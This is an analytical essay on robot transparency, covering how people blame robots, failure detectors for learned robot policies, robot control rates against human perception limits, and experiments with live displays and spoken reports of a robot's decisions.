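*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) built on observations of a hospital delivery robot with an experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. When it explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

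A later paper, *Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI*, wrongly cites the experiment as showing that people blamed the robot less when it explained itself. Kim and Hinds' own summary contradicts this. In a household, the explanation might persuade people not to blame the teenager who bumped the table, without improving their opinion of the robot.

Autonomy seems to affect blame and credit partly through appearance. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports that people blamed or credited the autonomous robot more even when its autonomy did not directly contribute to the task. *Who is responsible?* (2025) summarises a study by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human partner when the researchers portrayed it as autonomous, and about as much as the surroundings when they didn't.

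A robot may not recognise its own misbehaviour, which is why Theodorou and colleagues object to relying on alerts like those in Kim and Hinds' experiment. The score above has this limitation because it measures only how well the robot's readings match its predictions. If the dishes robot smoothly loads a wooden salad bowl that will crack in the wash, every reading matches and the score stays near 1.

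A person in the room might notice, though. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, 2023) proposes that robots look for signs of trouble in people's gaze, head movements, facial expressions and speech, because users don't always say when they are confused. If the owner winced, the robot could stop and ask about the salad bowl. The method fails when nobody is at home, and it requires the robot to watch people's faces, which further reduces their privacy.

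### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Suppose the dishes robot checks its readings 10 times a second, and the software wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of normal checks. An hour contains 36,000 checks, so the owner would get 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If each alarm saved 30 seconds of video, the robot would keep up to 18 minutes of footage for every hour in which nothing went wrong. If the robot worked an hour a day, limiting false alarms to one a week would require an error rate of one in 252,000 checks.

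A common remedy is to wait until several checks in a row exceed the threshold. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a shadow that causes an error at one check is still there a tenth of a second later. Independent errors would occur three in a row only once in a billion checks, or about once in three years of continuous operation. But if each false alarm has a 90% chance of repeating at the next check, the 36 errors an hour come in about 3.6 bursts, and 2.9 of those last for at least three checks. The user would then be interrupted about three times an hour instead of 36.

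Waiting also delays the warning. The third check comes 0.2 seconds after the first, by which time a falling glass has dropped about 20 centimetres. Similarly, a higher threshold prevents some false alarms, but the robot may miss mild faults or detect them late.

Researchers often build this trade-off into how they score detectors. With time-weighted accuracy, a detector that catches a failure halfway through the allowed time earns half the credit of one that catches it at the start. *ReAP* (2026) also reports the average time of the first alarm, and treats a missed failure as if the alarm had come at the end. Neither measure accounts for the stakes. A ten-second wait is far too long when a knife is slipping, but hardly matters when the robot is stuck in front of a closed dishwasher.

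A robot could therefore respond in stages. At the first high score, it could hold its arm still for 0.3 seconds. Even with 36 false alarms an hour, these pauses would total only 11 seconds. It would alert the owner only if the score stayed high. Pausing wouldn't save a glass that was already falling, and a sudden stop during some movements, such as pouring, could itself cause a spill.

Different failures may also need different detectors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which checks for erratic behaviour by measuring how the policy's planned actions change over time, and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task has stalled. If either detector can raise the alarm, their false alarms may add up. Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

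### Detectors for learned policies

Newer detectors monitor the policy's internal activity, not just the robot's sensors. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break this activity into features that they can match to concepts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". Their software, MIND, learns how these features behave in successful and failed runs. It raises an alarm when the resulting failure score stays above a threshold for several steps.

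In simulation, with the vision-language-action model π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, which is quick but gives no advance warning. At that false-alarm rate, a robot that loaded 20 dishes without a mishap would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.97^20), assuming each dish is a separate run and the errors are independent.

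Results on a real robot arm were weaker. When the robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version detected 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. It raised a false alarm in one successful attempt (13% of them). In a cup-stacking task, it detected every failure with the second cup but none with the first.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues present VLA-TuG, a detector meant to warn of failures before they happen. They trained it on the period before each failure because, they argue, a detector trained on what happens after a mistake learns to recognize failed runs rather than runs about to fail. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG improved a combined measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best previous detector they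 tested. The check takes less than a thousandth of a second per step, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

VLA-TuG's threshold is meant to keep the rate of false alarms below one chosen limit and the rate of early detections above another. Both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases, though this was still better than the 0% to 21% for the detectors it was compared with. Every home is unfamiliar to a robot at first, so an owner should expect more false alarms than the maker's tests suggest.

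A more basic doubt about such results is that researchers usually end a run when the robot succeeds but let a failing run continue to the time limit. A timer that goes off just after most successes have finished will therefore flag nearly every failure without using any sensors. Li and colleagues compared such a timer with FIPER, a detector that looks for unfamiliar camera images and uncertain actions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

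| Task | FIPER, whole run | Timer, whole run | FIPER, a quarter of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| PushT | 71% | 97% | 53% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| PushChair | 97% | 100% | Too few runs |

The timer matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. The last column covers only runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the maximum length. On those runs, a timer can do no better than 50%, and FIPER did only slightly better than that. When early alarms earned more credit, the timer was never significantly better than FIPER, and it was clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel.

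Li and colleagues confirmed the cause with another policy, where changing only the rule for ending runs raised the timer's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%. In a further test of 1,248 runs, they added camera images to information about the robot's position and actions. This raised the chance of ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one by only 0.35 percentage points, short of the 2 points they had set as a worthwhile gain. In their view, useful early warning of failures has not yet been established.

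MIND detected failures sooner than a simple timer in a comparison by Ahmed and colleagues. The timer, which raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones, took 49 to 158 steps after the start of a failure, while MIND took 10 to 28. A timer is still worth including in a household robot, because it needs little computation and an owner can easily understand "this bowl has taken 40 seconds and usually takes 12".

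### Reporting the event without guessing the cause

Detectors are much worse at identifying the type of failure. MIND passes its record of internal features to a language model, which writes a short note for each run, for example that the policy decided to close the gripper but never registered a grasp. For the model OpenVLA, the note gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. On the real stove task, it was right for 3 of the 8 failures that could be scored, and it often confused a lid that the robot had never grasped with one that it had failed to place. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, from a list of ten, and reports how often the right type is among its top three guesses. That measure is more useful for choosing a correction automatically than for telling an owner what happened.

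Reporting the wrong cause can do more harm than reporting none. If the robot says that a bowl slipped because it was wet, the owner may start drying the bowls while the real fault, a worn finger pad, gets worse. Until robots can diagnose faults better, the dishes robot should report what it measured and say that it doesn't know the cause: "At 19:42 my fingers closed further than expected, and the bowl is no longer in my hand. I don't know why."

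## How much faster does a robot decide than a person can follow?

Saying that report about the lost bowl aloud takes about eight seconds, during which the fast layer of the dishes robot sends another 1,600 motion commands. Theodorou and colleagues argue for leaving out detail because of this kind of mismatch. In their definition, they give no figure for the robot's speed or the person's, but they cite a 1994 paper by the psychologist Ernst Pöppel on how people perceive time. Whether they are right depends on which of the robot's outputs count as decisions and what the person has to do with them.

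### How often the software produces an output

A robot that waits for its large scene-interpreting model before every movement produces only 1 to 10 outputs a second, according to *UniFS* (2026). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, measured the effect with models of four sizes. The software produced 9.7 outputs a second with the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and 4.1 with the largest (8 billion). When the researchers let a small, fast layer run at its own rate and reuse the large model's latest output, the software produced 20 outputs a second whatever the size of the large model.

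The table below gives rates for several kinds of software. The rates for Helix and Helix 02 come from their maker, Figure. The others come from *GR00T N1* (2025), by the chipmaker NVIDIA; *Gemini Robotics* (2025), by Google; and the DASH experiments. Theodorou and colleagues mention "thousands" of calls a minute for reactive plans, so the table uses 2,000 as the minimum.

| Software | Output | Outputs per second | Time between outputs |
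|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive plan | Calls to plan elements | 33 or more | 30 ms or less |
| Helix, slow layer | Interpretation of the scene and instruction | 7 to 9 | 111 to 143 ms |
| Helix, fast layer | Targets for the upper body | 200 | 5 ms |
| Helix 02, balance layer | Commands to the joints' motors | 1,000 | 1 ms |
| GR00T N1, slow layer | Interpretation of the scene and instruction | 10 | 100 ms |
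| GR00T N1, fast layer | Motor actions | 120 | 8 ms |
| DASH, fast layer | Batches of motor actions | 20 | 50 ms |
| Gemini Robotics | Motor actions | 50 | 20 ms |

A robot can send commands at a high rate and still react slowly. Gemini Robotics sends 50 actions a second, but it takes about 250 ms to turn a camera image into a batch of actions, so the arm is always acting on an old image. *RIO* (2026) reports a 130 ms delay between observation and action for one policy on a small robot arm. With another widely used software package, the same policy and arm took 581 ms. A person needs about 250 ms to press a button when an expected light comes on. A robot that sends dozens of commands in that time may still respond to an outstretched hand later than a person would. A robot can react faster when it doesn't need its cameras, as with Helix 02's balance layer, which works from joint positions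 and body movement.

A learned policy depends on the timing it was built for, so running a robot's software more slowly to let people keep up may make it fail more often. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran policies in simulation at rates from 5 to 100 Hz instead of the 20 Hz they were trained at. Average success fell from 96.9% to 84.6% for π0.5, the most robust model, and from 97.3% to 41.9% for Cosmos Policy. These averages include faster rates as well as slower ones, so they don't isolate the effect of slowing down. Makers can instead have the arm move slowly without changing the control rate, which gives people more time but produces even more commands per dish.

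### Which outputs are decisions?

Counting every motion command as a decision event works for a log, but it overstates how often a robot decides, because a single calculation often produces many commands. Models from the company Physical Intelligence compute 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement. GR00T N1 computes 16 at a time in 64 ms, enough for 0.13 seconds of movement at 120 actions a second.

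The slow layer's outputs are better candidates, but counting them all still gives too high a figure. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), the objects in a scene and the demands of the task change about once a second, and often stay the same for several seconds. Reactive control, in contrast, has to respond to contact and small movements at 20 to 50 Hz. If the dishes robot's situation changes once a second, about seven of every eight slow-layer choices change nothing.

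Robot makers count fewer decisions than their robots' control rates suggest. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tasks "lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions". Making 300 decisions in five minutes, for example, would be one a second. Figure counted 61 actions in its four-minute dishwasher demonstration, or about one every four seconds. Figure doesn't define an action, so someone else might count more or fewer.

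For an end user, a sensible test is whether the robot could have done something else that the user would have noticed or minded. Picking up a wine glass before a bowl passes this test, but turning the wrist another tenth of a degree doesn't, unless it spills what the robot is carrying.

This test doesn't always pick out the slow layer. In DASH, the fast layer processes camera images itself, so it can change a movement before the large model has finished interpreting the same scene. If the fast layer swerves the arm around a child's hand, the owner will want to know why, but a record of only the slow layer's outputs wouldn't show the cause.

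The test also separates how fast a robot computes from how fast it works. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026), a Chinese news report on Figure's Helix 2.5, describes a robot that failed to grasp the last item in an untidy room and tried again from a different angle. Anybody watching could have followed that decision. The same robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which most people would do much faster. At 200 commands a second, it would have issued at least 15,000 commands per towel.

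### Pöppel's thirty milliseconds

According to Pöppel, people need about 30 ms between two stimuli to tell which came first, and the brain binds successive events into units of up to about three seconds, which people experience as the present.

The dishes robot sends six motion commands in 30 ms. If each command lit a different lamp, the robot's owner couldn't tell what order they flashed in. The claim in the 2017 definition is therefore literally true for the motion-command layer.

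But 30 ms is not a constant of human perception. In *What Happens in a Moment*, Elliott and Giersch (2016) put the usual thresholds for ordering stimuli, including Pöppel's, between 20 and 60 ms. They also describe an older experiment by Brecher, who repeatedly presented pairs of stimuli to 14 people. The shortest gap they could detect was 55.3 ms for touch and 56.9 ms for vision.

White (2020), in *The perceived present*, reports a much wider spread in a survey of published thresholds, from less than 1 ms to more than 100 ms, with no obvious peak. Some of the shortest probably don't measure time perception. In one experiment, listeners could tell the order of two brief sounds about 0.2 ms apart, but only because the two orders sounded like different versions of a consonant. White finds convincing evidence that people perceive two events as happening at different times once the gap reaches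 about 18 to 20 ms. This doesn't mean that perception runs in 20 ms frames, like a film.

The disagreement makes no difference for most of the robot software in the table. Outputs 5 ms apart are too close to order by any credible threshold. By almost all of the thresholds, people could order outputs 125 ms apart, like those of the dishes robot's slow layer, so the claim in the 2017 definition fails for that layer. The exact threshold matters only for software that runs at roughly 15 to 50 Hz. DASH's fast layer, for example, has an interval of 50 ms. People could order flashes that far apart if Pöppel's figure is right, but would see them as simultaneous if Brecher's is. The Bath group's own reactive plans are also near the boundary, since 2,000 calls a minute would be 30 ms apart if they were evenly spaced.

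People also respond to differences in timing that they can't see. In Poncelet and Giersch (2015), *Tracking Visual Events in Time in the Absence of Time Perception*, students watched two empty square frames appear on a screen, either together or 17 ms apart, a gap too short for them to notice. One or both frames then filled in, and the students pressed a button to show where this had happened first. When the filling-in came 75 to 100 ms after the frames, they responded faster on the side where the second frame had appeared, so some part of the visual system had registered the order. This hardly helps a robot's owner, who can't describe or deliberately act on an order they never consciously saw.

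Viewers also don't always lose useful information when events merge. Someone watching a robot's arm sees one smooth reach rather than several hundred position targets, and the reach is what they need to see. People follow each other's movements in the same way, without perceiving individual muscle contractions.

### From seeing to understanding

To make use of a stimulus, a person has to perceive it and work out what it is. White puts the earliest visual percept that people can report at 130 to 150 ms after the stimulus appears. By then the dishes robot has sent another 26 to 30 motion commands. More complex judgements take longer:

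| What the person perceives | Time after the stimulus appears | Motion commands at 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Something they can report | 130 to 150 ms | 26 to 30 |
| Whether a face is a friend's or a stranger's | About 250 ms | 50 |
| Whether somebody is looking at them or away | 420 to 580 ms | 84 to 116 |
| The layout of their surroundings | 300 to 1,000 ms | 60 to 200 |
| Movement that is hard to make out | Up to 3,000 ms | Up to 600 |

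These figures measure delay, not how many events a person can perceive per second. A person can start perceiving one event before they finish perceiving another, just as letters can arrive daily even if each takes a week in the post. So a delay of 150 ms doesn't mean that people can follow only six or seven events a second.

The attentional blink is better evidence of how much people can take in. When people look for two targets in quick succession, finding the first makes them likely to miss the second. *How do drivers mitigate the effects of naturalistic visual complexity?* (Kondyli, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) summarises research in which people fail to register targets less than 100 ms apart as separate events, and still make errors when the gap is between 100 and 500 ms. These intervals are longer than the thresholds for ordering flashes, presumably because people have to recognise the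 targets as well as notice them.

The slow layer of the dishes robot works within this range. Suppose it switches from carrying a bowl to setting it down, and an eighth of a second later to pulling the arm back because a child has reached across. If a screen showed both changes as they happened, the owner could easily read the first message and miss the second, more important one, even though they could easily tell two flashes apart at that interval.

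How much people miss also depends on what else is in view and what they are looking for. Kondyli and colleagues had 80 people drive through a virtual city and report changes in the street, such as a pedestrian suddenly behaving differently. People missed substantially more changes in visually complex streets, but they partly made up for this by concentrating on events that mattered for safety. A robot's owner might learn to do the same, for example by watching the knives on a crowded dinner table. But a new owner doesn't yet know what is dangerous about the robot, as drivers do about the road.

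Pöppel's longer window of about three seconds matters for sequences of events. Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014), in *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, tested it with silent film clips 12.8 seconds long. They divided each clip into windows and shuffled short pieces within each window. If people can piece together events that fall within about three seconds, shuffling should bother them much more when the windows are longer than that.

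In the first experiment, 15 people rated how hard each clip was to follow. The largest increase in difficulty came between windows of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds. A second experiment, with 28 people, narrowed this to between 2.0 and 2.8 seconds. The increase remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the picture changed from frame to frame.

This supports a limit of two to three seconds, but the effect was modest. In the first experiment, average ratings varied by only about 1.5 points on a nine-point scale. The researchers measured how difficult the clips felt, not whether people understood them. In three seconds, the dishes robot issues 600 motion commands and makes 24 slow-layer choices but, at Figure's rate, completes less than one action. An owner can therefore probably follow the chore action by action just by watching.

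### Eight hundred commands per sentence

If the robot explains itself aloud at an assumed 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds. The fast layer sends 12,000 commands a minute, so each sentence has to cover 800 of them.

The ratio is very different for other outputs. The table below includes a balance layer like Helix 02's, which the dishes robot doesn't have. The last column shows how long a person would take to review an hour of the robot's work at one item a second.

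| Output | Per minute | Per spoken sentence | Time to review one hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance commands (1,000 Hz) | 60,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Motion commands (200 Hz) | 12,000 | 800 | 200 hours |
| Slow-layer choices (8 Hz) | 480 | 32 | 8 hours |
| Actions, at Figure's rate | 15 | 1 | 15 minutes |

Speech is far too slow to describe each motion command, but a robot that talked constantly could just manage one sentence per action, although few owners would tolerate it. The ratio of 800 to 1 is therefore a poor measure of how much an explanation leaves out, because most of the 800 commands carry out one action, which the sentence can name accurately. The main difficulty for methods that reduce the stream is picking out the few commands or choices that the owner would not have expected.

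Text is somewhat faster than speech. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes 2.5 seconds to read, enough time for the robot to issue 500 commands. But the owner has to look away from the robot to read it.

A sentence about a robot's movement can also go out of date before the robot finishes saying it. At half a metre a second, the robot travels two metres in four seconds. If it starts to say "I am about to walk behind your chair with plates" as it sets off, it may have passed the chair before it finishes the sentence.

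### Which limit matters when?

It is easy to confuse three limits when comparing human and robot speeds: how far apart in time two events must be for a person to tell them apart, how long the person needs to understand them, and how long the person needs to act. The 2017 definition mentions only the first, which is seldom the reason a person can't keep up with a robot.

Timing matters when someone wants to establish what caused what. If the owner hears a glass crack and sees the arm jerk, the robot may have broken the glass, or it may have jerked in response to the crack. According to Elliott and Giersch, people may need a gap of 100 to 200 ms to notice that a sight and a sound were not simultaneous, so the owner could sincerely report the wrong order. A time-stamped log of commands at 200 Hz can place the jerk to within 5 ms. To place the crack as well, the robot needs a microphone or touch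 sensor with readings time-stamped by the same clock. Without time-stamped sensor readings, an investigator could also misjudge what information the robot was using when it moved, for example if a picture took 250 ms to affect the arm's movement.

Someone following the chore as it happens is limited more by the time needed to understand each flash on the screen than by the time needed to see it. If the flashes slowed from 200 a second to eight, the owner could see each one separately but not understand them all. Theodorou and colleagues are therefore right that a readable account must leave out detail, even when the robot decides slowly enough for a person to tell its decisions apart. Their argument from perception thresholds is weaker than it needs to be.

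Neither limit matters much to an owner who reads the record the next morning and can stop at any entry, although reading the whole record of one hour of washing-up would take 200 hours.

The time a person needs to act is critical when the robot could hurt someone or break something. A glass that slips off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in 0.39 seconds. Even an owner who expected the fall and reacted in a quarter of a second would have only 0.14 seconds left to catch the glass, which is too little time for even a short, clear explanation to help.

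A moving robot leaves a person more time, but not much. If it approaches someone at half a metre a second, and that person takes one second to notice and press a stop button, it covers 50 centimetres before it starts to brake. If the person instead holds up a hand and relies on the cameras, the delays measured in *RIO* would add another 7 to 29 centimetres.

So a useful warning has to come before the movement. A four-second sentence and a one-second reaction take five seconds, in which the robot travels 2.5 metres. A two-word warning such as "Hot pan!" reduces this to 1.8 seconds, in which the robot travels 90 centimetres. Both times are longer than the one second of movement that Physical Intelligence's models compute at a time, so the robot has to base the warning on a longer-term goal, such as carrying the pan to the sink, and be likely to stick to it.

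## Does showing a robot's decisions live help people understand it?

A screen, unlike a spoken warning, can show several of a robot's decisions at once and keep them visible until somebody looks. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether such a live display helps people understand a robot they have not encountered before.

### The robot and its six drives

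Their robot, R5, is a small, cheap tracked vehicle controlled by an Arduino, a circuit board popular with hobbyists. Infrared sensors at its corners detect nearby obstacles, and its moving head carries an ultrasonic rangefinder and a heat sensor. It searches for people, as a robot might after a building collapse or in a commercial cold store.

R5 runs a reactive plan with six drives. In order of priority, they are:

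1. Sleep shuts the robot down for a fixed time to save its battery. The priority of this drive starts very low and rises until the robot has slept. R5 sleeps only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it in the open.
2. Protect Motors stops the robot and signals for help when the motors draw too much current, for example because the robot has jammed.
3. Moving So Look makes the head scan for obstacles whenever the robot is moving.
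4. Detect Human starts when the robot has travelled some way since it last found a person, an obstacle is close ahead and the heat sensor picks up something warm. R5 then moves and flashes coloured lights to encourage the person to walk around in front of it, which keeps triggering the sensor.
5. Emergency Avoid backs the robot away from a very close obstacle and turns it towards the side that seems less blocked.
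6. Roam drives the robot around and adjusts its speed, whenever it isn't asleep.

Somebody who doesn't know this sees a little vehicle that trundles about, stops, flashes its lights and reverses away from a rubber duck.

### From the planner to the screen

As the plan runs, R5's planner, Instinct, reports whether each element has executed, succeeded, failed or hit an error, or is still in progress. It also reports when an element reads a sensor. R5 sends these reports over wifi to a computer, with the elapsed time in milliseconds. The display program, ABOD3, draws the plan as a tree and marks the reports on it, either live or alongside a video of the same run.

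Theodorou and colleagues write that an element flashes when the planner calls it and glows according to how many calls it has had. When the calls stop, the element dims over an interval the user can set. Users can also collapse branches of the tree they don't want to see.

Dimming keeps fast events visible long enough to read. A call that lasts 30 ms would be easy to miss, but with a dimming interval of three seconds, its label stays lit for most of that time. However, the viewer loses the order of events. If the light fades evenly, two elements called 30 ms apart differ in brightness by only 1%, so nobody could tell from the display which came first, although the stored log still has the order.

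The glow shows how often an element is called, not how important it is. Suppose the dishes robot had a display like this, with a label for each kind of choice its slow layer makes. The slow layer makes 24 choices in three seconds. If 23 of them are to keep carrying a bowl and one is to pull back from a child's hand, the bowl label glows brightly and the hand label only faintly. A developer may find the count more useful than an owner would, because two elements that keep interrupting each other will both stay lit.

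Collapsing the tree reduces the number of labels. In the experiments, the researchers showed only the top levels of R5's plan, mainly the six drives, which a person can read in a few seconds. The viewer could see that Emergency Avoid was running, but not why the robot turned left instead of right. If an owner collapsed the dishes robot's plan too far, to the single label "clear the table", that label would stay lit all evening and be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone understand why the arm had stopped.

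### Two experiments with R5

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute online video of R5 driving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. Twenty-two saw the plain video, and the other 23 saw a version with the ABOD3 display but got no explanation of it. The researchers matched the groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers.

Afterwards, people described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy without knowing which group it came from. The researchers dropped the question about stopping because it proved ambiguous, so the maximum total score was 6.

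The second experiment took place over three days at the At-Bristol science centre. Fifty-five adult visitors watched the real robot for at least three minutes and then answered the same questions on paper. A large monitor stood at the front of the pen, and the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others.

| | Video, no display | Video, display | Science centre, no display | Science centre, display |
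|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both experiments, and neither result is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). The size of the gain is less certain, as the published averages imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.5 to 2.6 points for the video and 0.7 to 2.6 for the science centre. Scores also varied more among people who had the display, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points compared with 1.4, so the display seems to have helped some viewers a lot and others hardly at all.

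The reported scale may also be wrong. For the science centre, the researchers reworded the question about stopping and included it in the analysis. Four questions worth two points each give a maximum of 8, but the paper still gives the scale as 0 to 6. Out of 8, a score of 3.52 would be 44% rather than 59%.

The display made people who watched the video more inclined to describe R5 as thinking, the opposite of what Wortham and colleagues had expected. They suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, so the number of steps involved surprised them. But the result was only borderline (p = 0.050), and the smaller rise at the science centre could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The display had no significant effect on ratings of R5's intelligence in either experiment.

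At the science centre, the display also made people much more confident. Nearly nine in ten said they understood what R5 was trying to do, but their answers earned at most 59% of the marks on average. The two figures measure slightly different things, since someone can understand the robot's objective without knowing why its lights flash. Even so, an owner this confident might stop checking what the robot is doing.

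### What people still got wrong

Some people who saw the display still badly misunderstood what the robot was doing. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an early report on the video experiment, quotes several such viewers who had science or engineering degrees. One wondered if R5 was making a 3D map, and at one stage thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was "aiming for the black spot in the picture". These viewers had labels such as Detect Human on the screen, but apparently guessed what R5 was doing from the objects in the pen.

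People can easily overlook a lit label. The display highlighted Sleep every time R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one person who saw it in the video gave sleep as the reason for the stops. Some people, though, took the question to be about R5's short pauses to scan ahead. At the science centre, the question specified the times when all the lights went out, and six visitors got it right. Even if all six had the display, they were fewer than a quarter of the visitors who had it.

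The labels also reveal some of the answers. "Detect Human" is almost a full description of R5's task, and visitors at the science centre could keep watching while they filled in the questionnaire. A display is supposed to name the robot's goals, but neither experiment included people who saw only a printed list of the six drives, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from seeing the decisions live. The questions also asked people to describe what R5 was doing and why, but not to predict what it would do next, which is the main reason an owner needs a mental model.

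Another weakness is that only one person marked the answers, so there is no way to tell how consistent the marks were. The marker didn't know which group each answer came from, which should have prevented favouritism, although an answer that repeated a label from the screen might have given its group away.

A label can mislead even when it correctly shows which drive is running. The heat sensor behind Detect Human also responds to animals, and Wortham and colleagues admit that the method isn't particularly accurate. An owner who saw "Detect Human" light up in front of the dog would wrongly think R5 had found a person.

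### The muttering robot

A robot may need another way to report its decisions if it works in a dark cold store or its user is looking at something else. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot speak about the behaviours it selected as it ran its reactive plan.

Speech can cover only a small part of what a planner does. If a plan makes 2,000 calls a minute, a robot speaking nonstop in three-word phrases at 150 words a minute can mention one call in 40. Listeners also have only one chance to catch each phrase, whereas a label on a screen takes a while to dim.

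Despite this, Wortham and Rogers found that speech significantly improved people's understanding, about as much as the live display did. It had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made their feelings about the robot slightly more positive. If these initial findings hold up, most of the benefit may come from hearing or seeing the name of the current behaviour at the right moment, rather than from the tree of plan elements around it. Speech also lets people keep watching the robot.

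In the 2018 doctoral thesis *Using Other Minds*, Wortham used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to reach larger and more international samples. Both the display and the speech again made people's accounts of the robot significantly more accurate. But no group's average accuracy passed 59% in any of the thesis's experiments.

People who watched a video of the talking robot were also much more likely to report that they understood its behaviour. This is worrying because, as Wortham suggests, talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. Owners can't rely on feeling that they understand the robot to judge whether a spoken explanation has worked. Asking them a few questions about what the robot will do next would be a better check.

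Wortham also gave the robot a simple cover that made it look like a bee. People rated the bee as more intelligent and more likeable than the bare machine, even though the two behaved almost identically. They understood the bee better too, possibly because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew their attention away from the display, so the display added less to their understanding. An expressive face on a household robot might similarly distract people from a screen on its chest.

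### The plan on a phone

ABOD3 needs a computer and a monitor, which few people would want to set up next to a household robot. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2019), Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues moved the display to an Android phone. The user points the phone's camera at the robot and draws a rectangle around it on the screen. The app, ABOD3-AR, then follows that part of the picture and shows the plan next to the robot.

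A phone screen has room for much less than a monitor, so the app initially shows only the high-level elements, with the drives numbered by priority. Tapping a drive opens its branch and hides the other drives. A server replaces the code numbers of plan elements with names and filters out low-level information before the data reaches the phone. Developers can switch on a view of the data as the phone receives it. Several people can watch the same robot on their own phones, each at a different level of detail.

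Forty-five people took part in a test of the app. They watched R5 in its pen for at least three minutes, some with the app and some without. The test took place in a public space at the University of Bath, according to *Robots That Make Sense* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019). In both papers, the text and tables disagree about which group had the app. The figures here follow the tables, which fit the researchers' conclusions.

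Rotsidis and colleagues conclude that people with the app formed more accurate mental models, which was their main hypothesis, but they report only some randomly chosen answers and no accuracy scores. One person with the app correctly wrote that R5 was exploring and trying to detect humans. The incorrect answer "Occasionally taking pictures" appears in the lists for both groups. The study therefore adds little to the evidence on understanding. It also found no difference in whether people thought R5 was thinking, with about half of each group saying yes.

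The app seemed to affect trust. Twenty people in each group answered whether they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, and 17 with the app said they would, compared with 11 without it. Rotsidis and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.038), but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives p = 0.08 for the same counts. The researchers suggest that the app eased worries about privacy because people could see that R5 had no recording equipment, which would be a good reason to trust it. But the app doesn't show how often R5 fails, so the extra trust wasn't based on evidence that the robot works well.

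Pointing a phone at a robot is fine for a quick check but less practical for following a whole chore, particularly for someone whose hands are full.

### Could a display spoil a companion?

Wortham and Theodorou hypothesize that openness could make a robot a worse companion because of how people ordinarily think about minds. People tend to think that intelligent things are alive, and that living things have interests of their own. Attention from such a creature suggests that we matter to it, which makes its company worth having. If a display reveals that a robot has no interests and exists only to keep somebody company, its attention may seem worthless.

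They also mention a possible exception. A television in the sitting room provides some company, although everybody knows it has no mind. Perhaps people suspend their disbelief, and could do the same with a robot whose plan they can see.

Theodorou and colleagues also reply on ethical grounds that a robot whose usefulness depends on exploiting its user's feelings ignores the British principles of robotics. Designers may therefore have to accept some loss of usefulness rather than abandon the rule against deceiving vulnerable users.

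The available results don't support the worry, though they hardly test it. At the science centre, 12 of the 27 people with the display said that R5 made them happy and 10 said that it made them excited. Of the 28 people without it, five reported each feeling. The overall difference in reported emotion was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the phone study, people with the app rated R5 as friendlier (3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.17 without it), livelier (4.14 and 3.30) and more alive (3.27 and 2.39). Only these three of the 11 scales showed significant differences, and the researchers mention no correction for testing so many. Several people without the app called R5 "he", but nobody with it did, so the app may have made R5 seem livelier without making it seem more like a person.

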